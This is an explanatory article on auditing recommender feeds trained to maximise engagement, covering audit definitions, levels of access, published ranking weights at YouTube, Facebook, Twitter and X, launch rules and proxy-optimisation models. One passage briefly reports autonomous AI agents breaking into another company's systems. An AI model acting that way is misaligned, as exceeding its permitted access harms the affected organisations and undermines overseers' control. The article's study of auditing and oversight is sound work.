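# Auditing the Outcomes of Commercial Objectives Optimised by Machine Learning

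## What is being audited, and what an audit has to show

A company runs a video app and trains its feed to maximise viewing time. Months later, some users receive long runs of distressing videos about self-harm. The software selected these videos to meet the company's goal, and no employee chose them or set out to show them to anyone.

The case is an illustration, but the arrangement is common. Social media feeds, online prices and chatbots can all depend on software trained to optimise for a measurable goal. Auditing the outcomes of such a goal means using whatever evidence exists to work out what the software did and why.

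### A goal, some data and a learned behaviour

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to complete a task. In the simplest case, a programmer writes every instruction. For example, a programmer who wants the newest videos at the top writes a rule that sorts them by date, and anyone can later read that rule to see why a video came first. In machine learning, people instead supply a goal and data, and a procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on the goal, without anyone writing down the resulting behaviour.

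The *objective function* is the quantity that the procedure maximises or minimises. *Training* is the stage when the procedure adjusts the model, and *deployment* is the use of the model on real customers. In a video feed the two overlap, because what people watch today can become training data for next week's version of the model.

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items for each user. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes such a system as combining several algorithms with business considerations, design features, user controls and moderation policies. The company running the system decides whether it should aim to increase time spent on the service, meet users' needs, provide variety, or pursue some mixture of these.

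Platforms can measure the time users spend more easily than what they need. They therefore usually use *engagement*, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, to approximate what a user would find relevant or useful, according to *Evaluating recommender systems*, a study by Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023) for the British regulator Ofcom. Engagement is then a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer or user cares about. The runs of distressing videos are an *unintended outcome*, an effect that the designers did not set as a goal, whether or not they could have foreseen it.

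This limits what an investigator can find by reading the program. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed algorithm audits as a research method in *Auditing Algorithms*. They warned that no disclosed ranking program will contain a line instructing it to discriminate by race, and that harm may appear only when the program runs on a particular body of data. They cited Reddit, a discussion site that published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers who read it disagreed publicly about what it did.

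### What counts as an audit

An *audit* is a systematic examination of a system against a stated question or standard, by its owner or by others. Some researchers define it more narrowly. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) require the examination to be independent and typically expect it to test compliance with rules set beforehand. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of the field, Bandy (2021) counted any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. The first, wider definition suits commercial objectives better because a company's own experiments can supply the best evidence about its feed, and there may be no agreed standard for how much distressing video is too much.

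However, an audit's conclusion depends heavily on the question the auditor sets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found a higher rate of false positives, people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, among Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same underlying data but disagreed about what fairness required.

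*Auditability* is the degree to which a qualified examiner could establish what a system did and which choices caused it. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system works. A company could publish a clear account of its feed and still leave it hard to audit if it had deleted the logs of what each user saw. An opaque model with full logs and saved past versions might be easier to examine.

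Algorithm auditing descends from tests for racial discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how American civic groups and researchers worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to gather evidence of discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers went through the process of seeking a home in person. Researchers later sent employers matched fictitious résumés under names that signalled different races. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the same method on internet platforms, with computer programs or paid users as the testers. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one company, which is likely to resist.

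Algorithm auditing still reflects its origins in discrimination testing. Of the 62 audits that Bandy reviewed, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and only 8 examined recommendation algorithms. The review excluded five papers about how a system had been developed, on the ground that they did not substantially audit the algorithm itself. That exclusion is reasonable for discrimination testing. A résumé test varies the applicant and leaves the employer alone, so it can show that race changed the result. To show that maximising viewing time changed the result, an investigator has to vary the system or find records of what its designers did.

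### Four questions

People who ask whether "the algorithm" is to blame for the distressing videos are usually asking several things at once:

1. What did the system do?
2. Did the algorithm cause the outcome?
3. Which design choice caused it?
4. Who should answer for it?

**What the system did** is a descriptive question: how many users received distressing videos, how many in a row, and over what period. Someone has to decide what counts as distressing, and the platform's filters are of limited help because the videos at issue got past them. YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, based on a random sample labelled by people. Pattrn notes that the rate doesn't measure severity. It is also an average over the whole platform, so it can be very low even if a small group of users have feeds containing little but such videos.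 A single shocking feed, however, can't show how widespread the pattern is, because feeds differ from person to person.

**Whether the algorithm caused the outcome** requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened had one specified thing been different. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that distressing videos made up 8% of what a group of teenagers saw. Some of the teenagers may have searched for them. Some researchers argue that "rabbit holes", in which a system recommends ever more extreme material, occur more often among users who already seek such material out. An auditor therefore needs a *baseline*, an alternative system with which to compare the real one. Write *Y*(current) for the share of distressing videos under the existing feed and *Y*(baseline) for the share the same people would have seen under the alternative. The effect is then

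*Y*(current) − *Y*(baseline).

An algorithm's measured effect depends on the baseline. If the algorithm gives 8%, it adds three percentage points compared with a feed of recent posts that would have given 5%, but removes one compared with a list of the most popular videos that would have given 9%. No baseline is neutral, since even a chronological feed favours people who post often and people in nearby time zones.

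That comparison treats the feed as a single block, so it can't identify which design choice caused the distressing run. A large recommender typically filters out content that breaks the rules, picks candidates from what is left, ranks them by predicted interest and then reorders the list for variety. The distressing run might come from the decision to maximise viewing time, a filter that missed the videos, or a reordering step too weak to break up repetition. To tell these causes apart, an auditor has to change one and hold the rest fixed, or trace a known case back through the records of each stage.

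A company can stop an outcome without learning its cause. In 2021 a Facebook feature asked people who had watched a video of a Black man and the police whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about primates". According to Pattrn, Facebook disabled the feature and then turned to a root cause analysis to find out how the video had been given that label.

People can disagree about **who should answer for an outcome** even when its cause is clear. From the 1960s American Airlines ran a reservation system, SABRE, that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and the company came to arrange the display to favour its own flights. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system, so nobody needed an experiment to establish cause or intent. The remaining question was whether an airline should be free to do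 this without disclosing it. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues compare the SABRE case with one that involved no such intent. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders marked videos with sexualised thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical videos, which apparently led the recommender to offer them to people who had just watched news or politics. The uploaders were exploiting a feature that YouTube had built, and YouTube paid them a share of the advertising revenue. The researchers found nothing illegal and no ill intent among the designers, but they thought the pattern deserved scrutiny, while acknowledging that they were extrapolating about its wider effects. Dividing responsibility between YouTube and the uploaders requires a standard of conduct, which measuring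 the recommender cannot provide.

Answering one of these questions never settles the next by itself, but they do not always have to be answered in order. For example, a law could hold a company responsible for failing to check its feed for risks, even if nobody can now establish which design choice caused the harm.

### Who does the auditing

The company is best placed to find causes, because its staff can see the logs and the model and can give different versions of the feed to different users. However, Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

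**A hired auditor** may get some of the same access. TikTok engaged the software company Oracle to audit its recommender. Sources differ on what to call this arrangement. Pattrn calls it a second-party audit and reserves "third party" for people with no official relationship to the platform. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" for the other side of a contract, such as a public body checking a product it has bought, and "third party" for an ostensibly independent examiner engaged for the purpose. Under that definition, some people would call a consultant paid by the company a third party, while others would say the work isn't external oversight because the company is paying for it.

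Asking who chose the questions and who can edit the report is more informative. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example. After autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

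A regulator may be able to demand documents and logs as well as test the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, treats technical auditing as one part of a wider regulatory inspection. Independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups choose their own questions but depend on public data, test accounts or what users agree to share. They cannot run experiments on the platform itself. Pattrn estimates that platforms' latest developments and findings may take two to five years to appear in academic literature.

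### What the auditor can reach

These auditors differ most in what they can see and change. The table lists four levels of access and the evidence each can provide in a case like the video feed.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Collect what real users saw, from public pages or donated data | What the system did, for the people in the sample |
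| Ability to query | Choose the inputs, through test accounts or a programming interface, and record the outputs | How the outputs change with, say, a user's apparent age or viewing history |
| Code and data | Read the program, inspect the model, study the training data and design documents | Which choices the designers made, and which of them could have contributed |
| Ability to run experiments | Change the live system for randomly chosen users | Whether the algorithm, or one design choice, changed what real users saw |

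Much of the literature uses a different set of labels, from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define *black-box* access as the ability to submit inputs and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited information about the model's internals, and *white-box* access opens the whole model, including the ability to train it further. They add *outside-the-box* access, which covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. None of the four by itself lets an auditor vary a live service for randomly chosen users. This is a serious gap for a video feed, because the outcome depends on how people respond to what they see, and an auditor cannot observe those responses by running a copy of the model.

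Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited and requires no theory of how that system works internally. Casper and colleagues object that there are too many possible inputs to test and that auditors cannot study a system's parts separately from its outputs alone. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access could be the minimum an audit needs and still not be enough.

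Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model's interior each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across a population of 1,650 small models, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access to the interior. Interior access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both were laboratory simulations on small models, not tests of a commercial feed, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Still, the results count against any single rule about how much access an auditor needs, because describing an outcome may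 take little more than a large number of observations, while catching a company that doctors its answers requires access to its model's interior.

Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, compared audits of harmful content with audits of platforms suspected of favouring their own products. They concluded that outside auditors can still produce meaningful findings with restricted access, but that precise causal findings are much more feasible when the platform cooperates.

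Some of the evidence lies outside the software. Auditors cannot tell from a model why a team chose viewing time over, say, user survey results, or whether anyone had warned of the consequences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most advanced AI systems, recommends that auditors receive meeting notes, decision logs, incident reports and internal risk assessments as well as the model. For the video feed, these records could show who approved the goal and what that person knew at the time, if someone recorded that information.

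## How a commercial goal becomes a number to maximise

A ranking program cannot order videos by a goal as broad as higher revenue. After approving such a goal, people at the company also have to choose a measurable stand-in for it, the user actions that a model will predict, the weights that combine those predictions, and the test result that a new version must achieve before launch. The table shows what these choices might look like at the video app. Job titles vary between companies, and in a small one the same engineer may make most of the choices.

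| Step | Example choice | Who usually makes it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | Raise advertising revenue by keeping users on the app | Executives | Strategy papers, board minutes, staff targets |
| Proxy | Treat daily viewing time as the measure of success | Product managers and data scientists | Metric definitions, dashboards |
| Prediction targets | Predict whether each user will finish, like or share each video | Machine-learning engineers | Training code and training data |
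| Weights | Count a predicted share as much as ten predicted likes | Ranking engineers and product managers | A configuration file and its version history |
| Launch rule | Release a new version only if viewing time rises in a test | Product leads | Test reports and sign-offs |

### From revenue to engagement

A platform could train its feed directly on revenue. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) reports that this approach is most developed in online shopping, where a recommendation can lead straight to a purchase. In other businesses, recommendations are less directly tied to revenue. A subscription service makes money by keeping subscribers, and current recommenders are poor at handling outcomes that take a long time to appear. A service funded by advertising often has separate recommenders for content and ads, each with its own objective,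 so the content feed may be trained without any revenue figure.

Platforms use engagement as a substitute measure because they can record it within seconds, and because some evidence links it to *retention*, meaning that users keep coming back. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which feeds ranked by engagement retained more users than chronological ones. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites randomised experiments at Twitter in which engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

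This is decent evidence for the proxy as a whole. But it compares one complete feed with another, so a product manager can't use it to tell whether an extra angry reply improves retention as much as an extra like.

### What the model learns to predict

"Engagement" is still too vague to train on, so engineers have to pick particular actions for a model to predict. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten actions, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. According to a December 2021 press report, TikTok's model predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment on it.

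YouTube's engineers published one such choice in detail. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that first picks candidate videos and then ranks them. The ranking model predicted expected watch time instead of the probability of a click. The design is now ten years old and may not describe YouTube today, but it shows how a small change in training can replace one objective with another.

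The engineers started from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event from past examples. It outputs the logarithm of the *odds*, the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". If YouTube shows a video *N* times and users click on it *k* times, ordinary logistic regression trained on those examples would estimate the odds of a click as *k*/(*N* − *k*).

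YouTube changed how much each example counted. As *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out, an example with a click counted in proportion to the time the user then spent watching, while an example without a click counted as 1. If *T*ᵢ is the watch time after click *i*, the learned odds become

odds = Σ*T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*).

Dividing the top and bottom by *N* gives

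odds = E[*T*] / (1 − *P*),

where E[*T*] is the average watch time each time the video appears, with zero for the occasions when nobody clicks, and *P* is the share of appearances that lead to a click. When *P* is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the odds are close to E[*T*]. The system only has to take the exponential of the model's output to turn the logarithm back into odds, and it has an estimate of expected watch time.

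Some invented figures show the difference this makes. YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but people leave after 20 seconds. The second gets 20 clicks and people stay for 300 seconds. A model trained on clicks would prefer the first video by five to one. The first earns only 2 seconds of viewing per appearance, however, and the second earns 6, so a model trained on watch time would prefer the second. The weighted odds come out at 2.2 and 6.1, slightly above the true values. (The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common: at a click rate of one half, the estimate would be double the true figure.)

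Only the weighting of the training examples changes. The code that sorts videos by the model's output could stay the same, so an auditor who received only that code would not see the change.

### Combining the predictions

A model that predicts ten actions produces ten numbers for every post, and a feed needs a single order. The usual solution is a *ranking score*, a weighted sum of the predictions:

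score = Σₖ *w*ₖ × P(action *k* | user, item).

Here P(action *k* | user, item) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *k* on this item, and *w*ₖ is the weight that the company gives to that action. The model learns the probabilities from data, while people set the weights in the systems described below.

Take two posts competing for the top of one user's feed. The model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. It gives post B a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. The weight on a like is 1.

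| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |

The model's predictions are the same in every row and could be perfectly accurate. The user sees a different post first because someone edited one number in a configuration file, so testing the model for errors would not explain the change. A model error can also change the order without any edit to the file. If the model starts to overestimate replies by a factor of two, the effect on the order is the same as doubling the reply weight.

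In 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and it turned that phrase into a set of weights. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, the formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. If the replies in the example all counted as significant comments, post B would have the higher score, 0.94 to 0.40. The score does not depend on whether the commenters are congratulating each other or quarrelling.

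Twitter published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, including a text file that listed weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reported that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered 75. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* instead puts a reply at 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. Twitter may have changed the number between the two readings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms change such weights often and that Twitter updated the file once soon after releasing it. Either value puts post B well ahead of post A. If two posts had closer scores, the discrepancy could decide their order, and an auditor would need to know which value Twitter was using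 that day.

### What X disclosed in 2026

In 2026, X (Twitter until July 2023) published new code for its default "For You" feed in several stages. The documentation released in January, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes a large neural network that predicts engagement and a final score that is a weighted combination of those predictions. Dataconomy reported that X withheld the weights, citing "security reasons". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the researcher John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it was no use for auditing.

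In May, X added more code, including a pipeline for running the system. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than sixty named parameters, including weights for likes and reports, but that the file holding their values was missing.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the values, which arrived on 13 August. The table gives a selection.

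| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, as in the bottom row of the worked example, so post B would come first.

People misread the table almost at once. They divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August X's developers added a note to the code explaining the mistake. The report weight multiplies the predicted probability that the viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. According to the note, reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. In a hypothetical case where the probability of a like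 is 0.05 and that of a report is 0.00005, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012.

The same arithmetic means that the actions that matter most need not have the largest weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's account of the August code, notes that each predicted second of looking at a post has a weight of 0.004. It would take 125 predicted seconds to match a like predicted with certainty, but likes are never certain. In an invented example, if the model predicts that a user will look at a post for 10 seconds and has a 0.05 chance of liking it, the looking adds 0.04 to the score and the like adds 0.025. The balance on real posts depends on the model's predictions for them. Someone who wants to know what X's feed mostly rewards therefore needs the typical size of each prediction and how much it varies from post to post, as well as the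 list of weights.

X also changes the order of posts after computing the weighted sum. In the August configuration, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the share kept never falls below 25%. X can also move one post by an author with few followers up to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out similar posts. Finally, the part of the system that inserts ads can reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear only next to suitable ones, which means advertising can affect the order of the feed even though it has no weight in the ranking score.

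Much of what an auditor would want is still missing from X's release. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying spammers could exploit them. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing* (2026), also lists as missing the advertising auction, several cut-off values and the trained values of the live prediction model.

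That last omission is the most serious for anyone trying to explain a particular feed, because the formula needs both weights and probabilities, and X has published only the weights. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model before the release, which suggests that the code works. But a copy trained on other data will make different predictions, so they could not use it to work out why a real user saw one post above another.

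Readers also have to trust that X runs the code it published. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July that outside reviewers would check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The reviewers would have to account for different users getting different versions, since Antipov notes that some settings for the small-author boost depend on a user's experimental group.

One weight has a fairly well documented history. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that on 13 July Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to make posts more visible between people who follow each other. He said that the algorithm had lacked this information and that replies had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. In the August code, the reply weight for original posts between such pairs rises from 5 to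 20, which appears to be the same change. Few other weights on any platform are so easy to trace, but an auditor would still need to find the test result that persuaded X to keep the change.

X presented the August release as a matter of fairness to people who post. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it said it wanted them to be able to work out whether the platform was limiting their reach. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what the feed is for. X's documentation describes the score as a combination of predicted engagements, without specifying how much revenue or retention the company expects that engagement to bring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) write that social media feeds in general still optimise mainly for predicted clicks, shares and likes.

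### The launch rule as a second optimiser

Before a platform changes its feed for everyone, it usually runs an *A/B test*. Randomly chosen users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares the results. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use these tests to find the ranking algorithms that retain the most users.

Suppose the video app's engineers try 100 changes in a year. Some adjust the ranking weights, and others move a button, start the next video automatically or send notifications at a different hour. No model in the company is trained on viewing time. Half the changes would raise viewing time by 0.2% and half would lower it by 0.2%, but nobody can tell beforehand which are which. Launching all 100 would barely change viewing time. If the company launches only the 50 that raise it in a test, and their effects compound, viewing time ends the year about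 10.5% higher.

The company has optimised for viewing time by trial and selection. (Real tests are noisy, so some changes would pass by luck and the true gain would be smaller.) Its engineers could truthfully say that no algorithm has viewing time as its objective function, and a check of the training code would confirm this, because the objective is in the launch rule.

Launch rules also affect the formulas. An engineer who is unsure whether a reply should weigh 3 or 10 can test both and keep whichever retains more users. If the configuration file then says 10, that number was chosen for its effect on retention, although it looks like somebody's judgement about the value of conversation. YouTube's 2016 ranking worked partly in this way. Covington and Adams wrote that the company constantly tuned its final ranking objective using live test results, although the objective generally remained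 a simple function of expected watch time.

The choice of metric matters most when metrics disagree. Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, a blog post from a company that sells recommendation software, describes how the streaming service Tubi changed what its model predicts. Tubi had been training the model to predict clicks, with examples weighted by watch time. It switched to predicting watch time directly, using a statistical method suited to data in which most values are zero and a few are very large. Revenue from video on demand rose by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, but a simpler measure of conversion dipped slightly, so Tubi would have rejected the change if it had required conversion to rise.

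The more strictly a company applies a launch rule, the more the rule shapes the product. Managers can overrule a test result, and many companies set limits as well as targets, such as refusing any change that increases complaints. These limits become part of what the company optimises for, and they protect users only against harms that the company measures. To find out which rule a company actually followed, an auditor would need to see the changes it rejected as well as those it launched. Fifty launches that all raised viewing time prove little if the company tested no other changes. There would be strong evidence that the company selected changes by viewing time if it had rejected fifty that lowered it, including some that users said they liked.

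Even when the launch metric is known, it can be hard to predict what behaviour it selects for. Before their 2023 audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues registered a prediction that a platform testing for retention would end up with a feed that made people happier and less angry, since happy users should be more likely to return. Participants reported feeling happier after reading the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected than after reading the chronological ones, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

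## How maximising a stand-in measure produces results nobody chose

Twitter could have produced that mixture of feelings without anyone at the company wanting it. A proxy can lead to unwanted results because it contains errors, because it leaves out things people value, because people's behaviour differs from what they would choose on reflection, or because the data carry the effects of prices and inequality elsewhere. An auditor who knows which of these caused the result has a better idea of what to change.

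### Selecting for high scores also selects for errors

Suppose the video app ranks videos by a score *U*, which stands in for *V*, the value that viewers get from a video. The score contains an error *E*, so

*U* = *V* + *E*.

Across all videos the errors may average zero. Among the videos with the highest scores they don't, because a video can reach the top by being good or by having a large error in its favour, and many do so through a bit of both. If *V* and *E* are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, the average value of the videos that score *u* is

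E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)),

where E[ ] means "the average of" and var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a video that scores 4 has an expected value of 2.

The same formula applies to launch tests. If a change raises viewing time by 0.4% in a test, and random noise varies as much as the true effects of such changes, the company should expect a lasting gain of 0.2%.

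This is disappointing, but it isn't harmful. A video that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 3, so ranking by the score beats ranking at random. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against a learned measure of quality, likewise argues that if independent noise of this sort were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the proxy. In its experiments, true quality rose and then fell, so such noise could not have been the only problem.

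Harm needs a proxy that rewards something that lowers value. Lurid thumbnails, for example, might raise a video's score while making it worse to watch. If *V* and *E* vary together in this way, the formula becomes

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × (var(*V*) + cov(*V*, *E*)) / var(*U*),

where the covariance, cov, is negative when worse videos tend to have larger errors in their favour. Take var(*V*) = 1, var(*E*) = 4 and cov(*V*, *E*) = −1.5. Then var(*U*) is 2, and a video that scores 4 has an expected value of −1. A proxy this bad does damage from the start, and the company could discover the problem by asking a sample of viewers. It is harder to spot a proxy that works over the ordinary range of scores and fails only at the extremes.

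Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs from the true goal by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can become useless for the true goal or even damage it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the true value and the error are independent and again found an example in which very large errors lead to over-optimisation.

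Errors are also the easiest of these problems to correct, at least for a company that knows how large they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, recommends estimating the value behind each score instead of using the score itself. For example, a new video with few views might have an error variance three times the variance of value. If it scores 4, its expected value is 1. An established video whose error variance equals the variance of value has an expected value of 1.5 if it scores 3, so it should rank higher. If the errors are equally large for every video, the correction lowers the company's expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

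### Goods left out of the formula

Optimising a proxy can do damage if the proxy leaves something out, even if it measures everything it includes perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources stop all of them from rising together. The designer includes only some of the attributes in the proxy, and an optimiser then raises the proxy as far as the limits allow.

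If this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. The figures below apply these rules to an invented starting point.

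| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while total value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. A company that checked midway would have good reason to think the proxy was working.

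The loss in the table is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss can become arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of total value, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be *compact*. This loosely means that any big enough push in one direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state.

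A more concrete set of conditions guarantees compactness. As each attribute grows, it must add less and less value per unit of resources, with the gain tending to zero. Total value and total resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The resources needed per unit increase in any attribute must never fall below some fixed positive amount.

The reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, were mostly positive but raised doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Those doubts seem fair, since nobody has measured the attributes of a real feed well enough to check whether the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem is better evidence that early success with a proxy can mislead than that any particular platform has gone past its peak.

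One remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the optimiser works. Another is to keep updating the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the table, a unit spent on revenue or quality brings seven times as much value as one spent on diversity or well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy. Midway through, a unit brings the same value whichever of the four it is spent on, and the designers should stop or choose a new proxy. Updating the proxy works only if the optimiser moves slowly enough for people to react and they can see the omitted attributes changing. That is difficult when well-being was left out because nobody could measure it.

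### Watching more than one wants to watch

A platform that cares only about its users' happiness can still misjudge what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have enjoyed the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

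Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only what the reflective self wants as the user's real preference. The user looks at one item after another. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Until the reflective self stops wanting more, each item is worth *v* on average. Looking at any item means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. They call *p* the content's "moreishness".

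A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the user stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, gaining nothing and losing *W* on each. If the user visits at all,

average items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In the table, *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items.

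| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. Viewing rises steadily until the user suddenly quits, which the platform cannot predict from data on session length. A platform could also reach eight items per visit by offering content that stays interesting for longer (*q* = 0.875, *p* = 0), which would make the net value 8 instead of 2.

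Retention gives little more warning in this model. The user judges whether the whole visit is worthwhile and keeps coming back until its net value drops below zero. A launch rule based on retention would catch the last row of the table but miss the fall from 5 to 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. Raghavan's (2022) summary of the paper illustrates the second case with someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video solves the problem quickly, whereas a series of confusing ones keeps the person watching for longer and leaves them worse off, even though they aren't acting on impulse.

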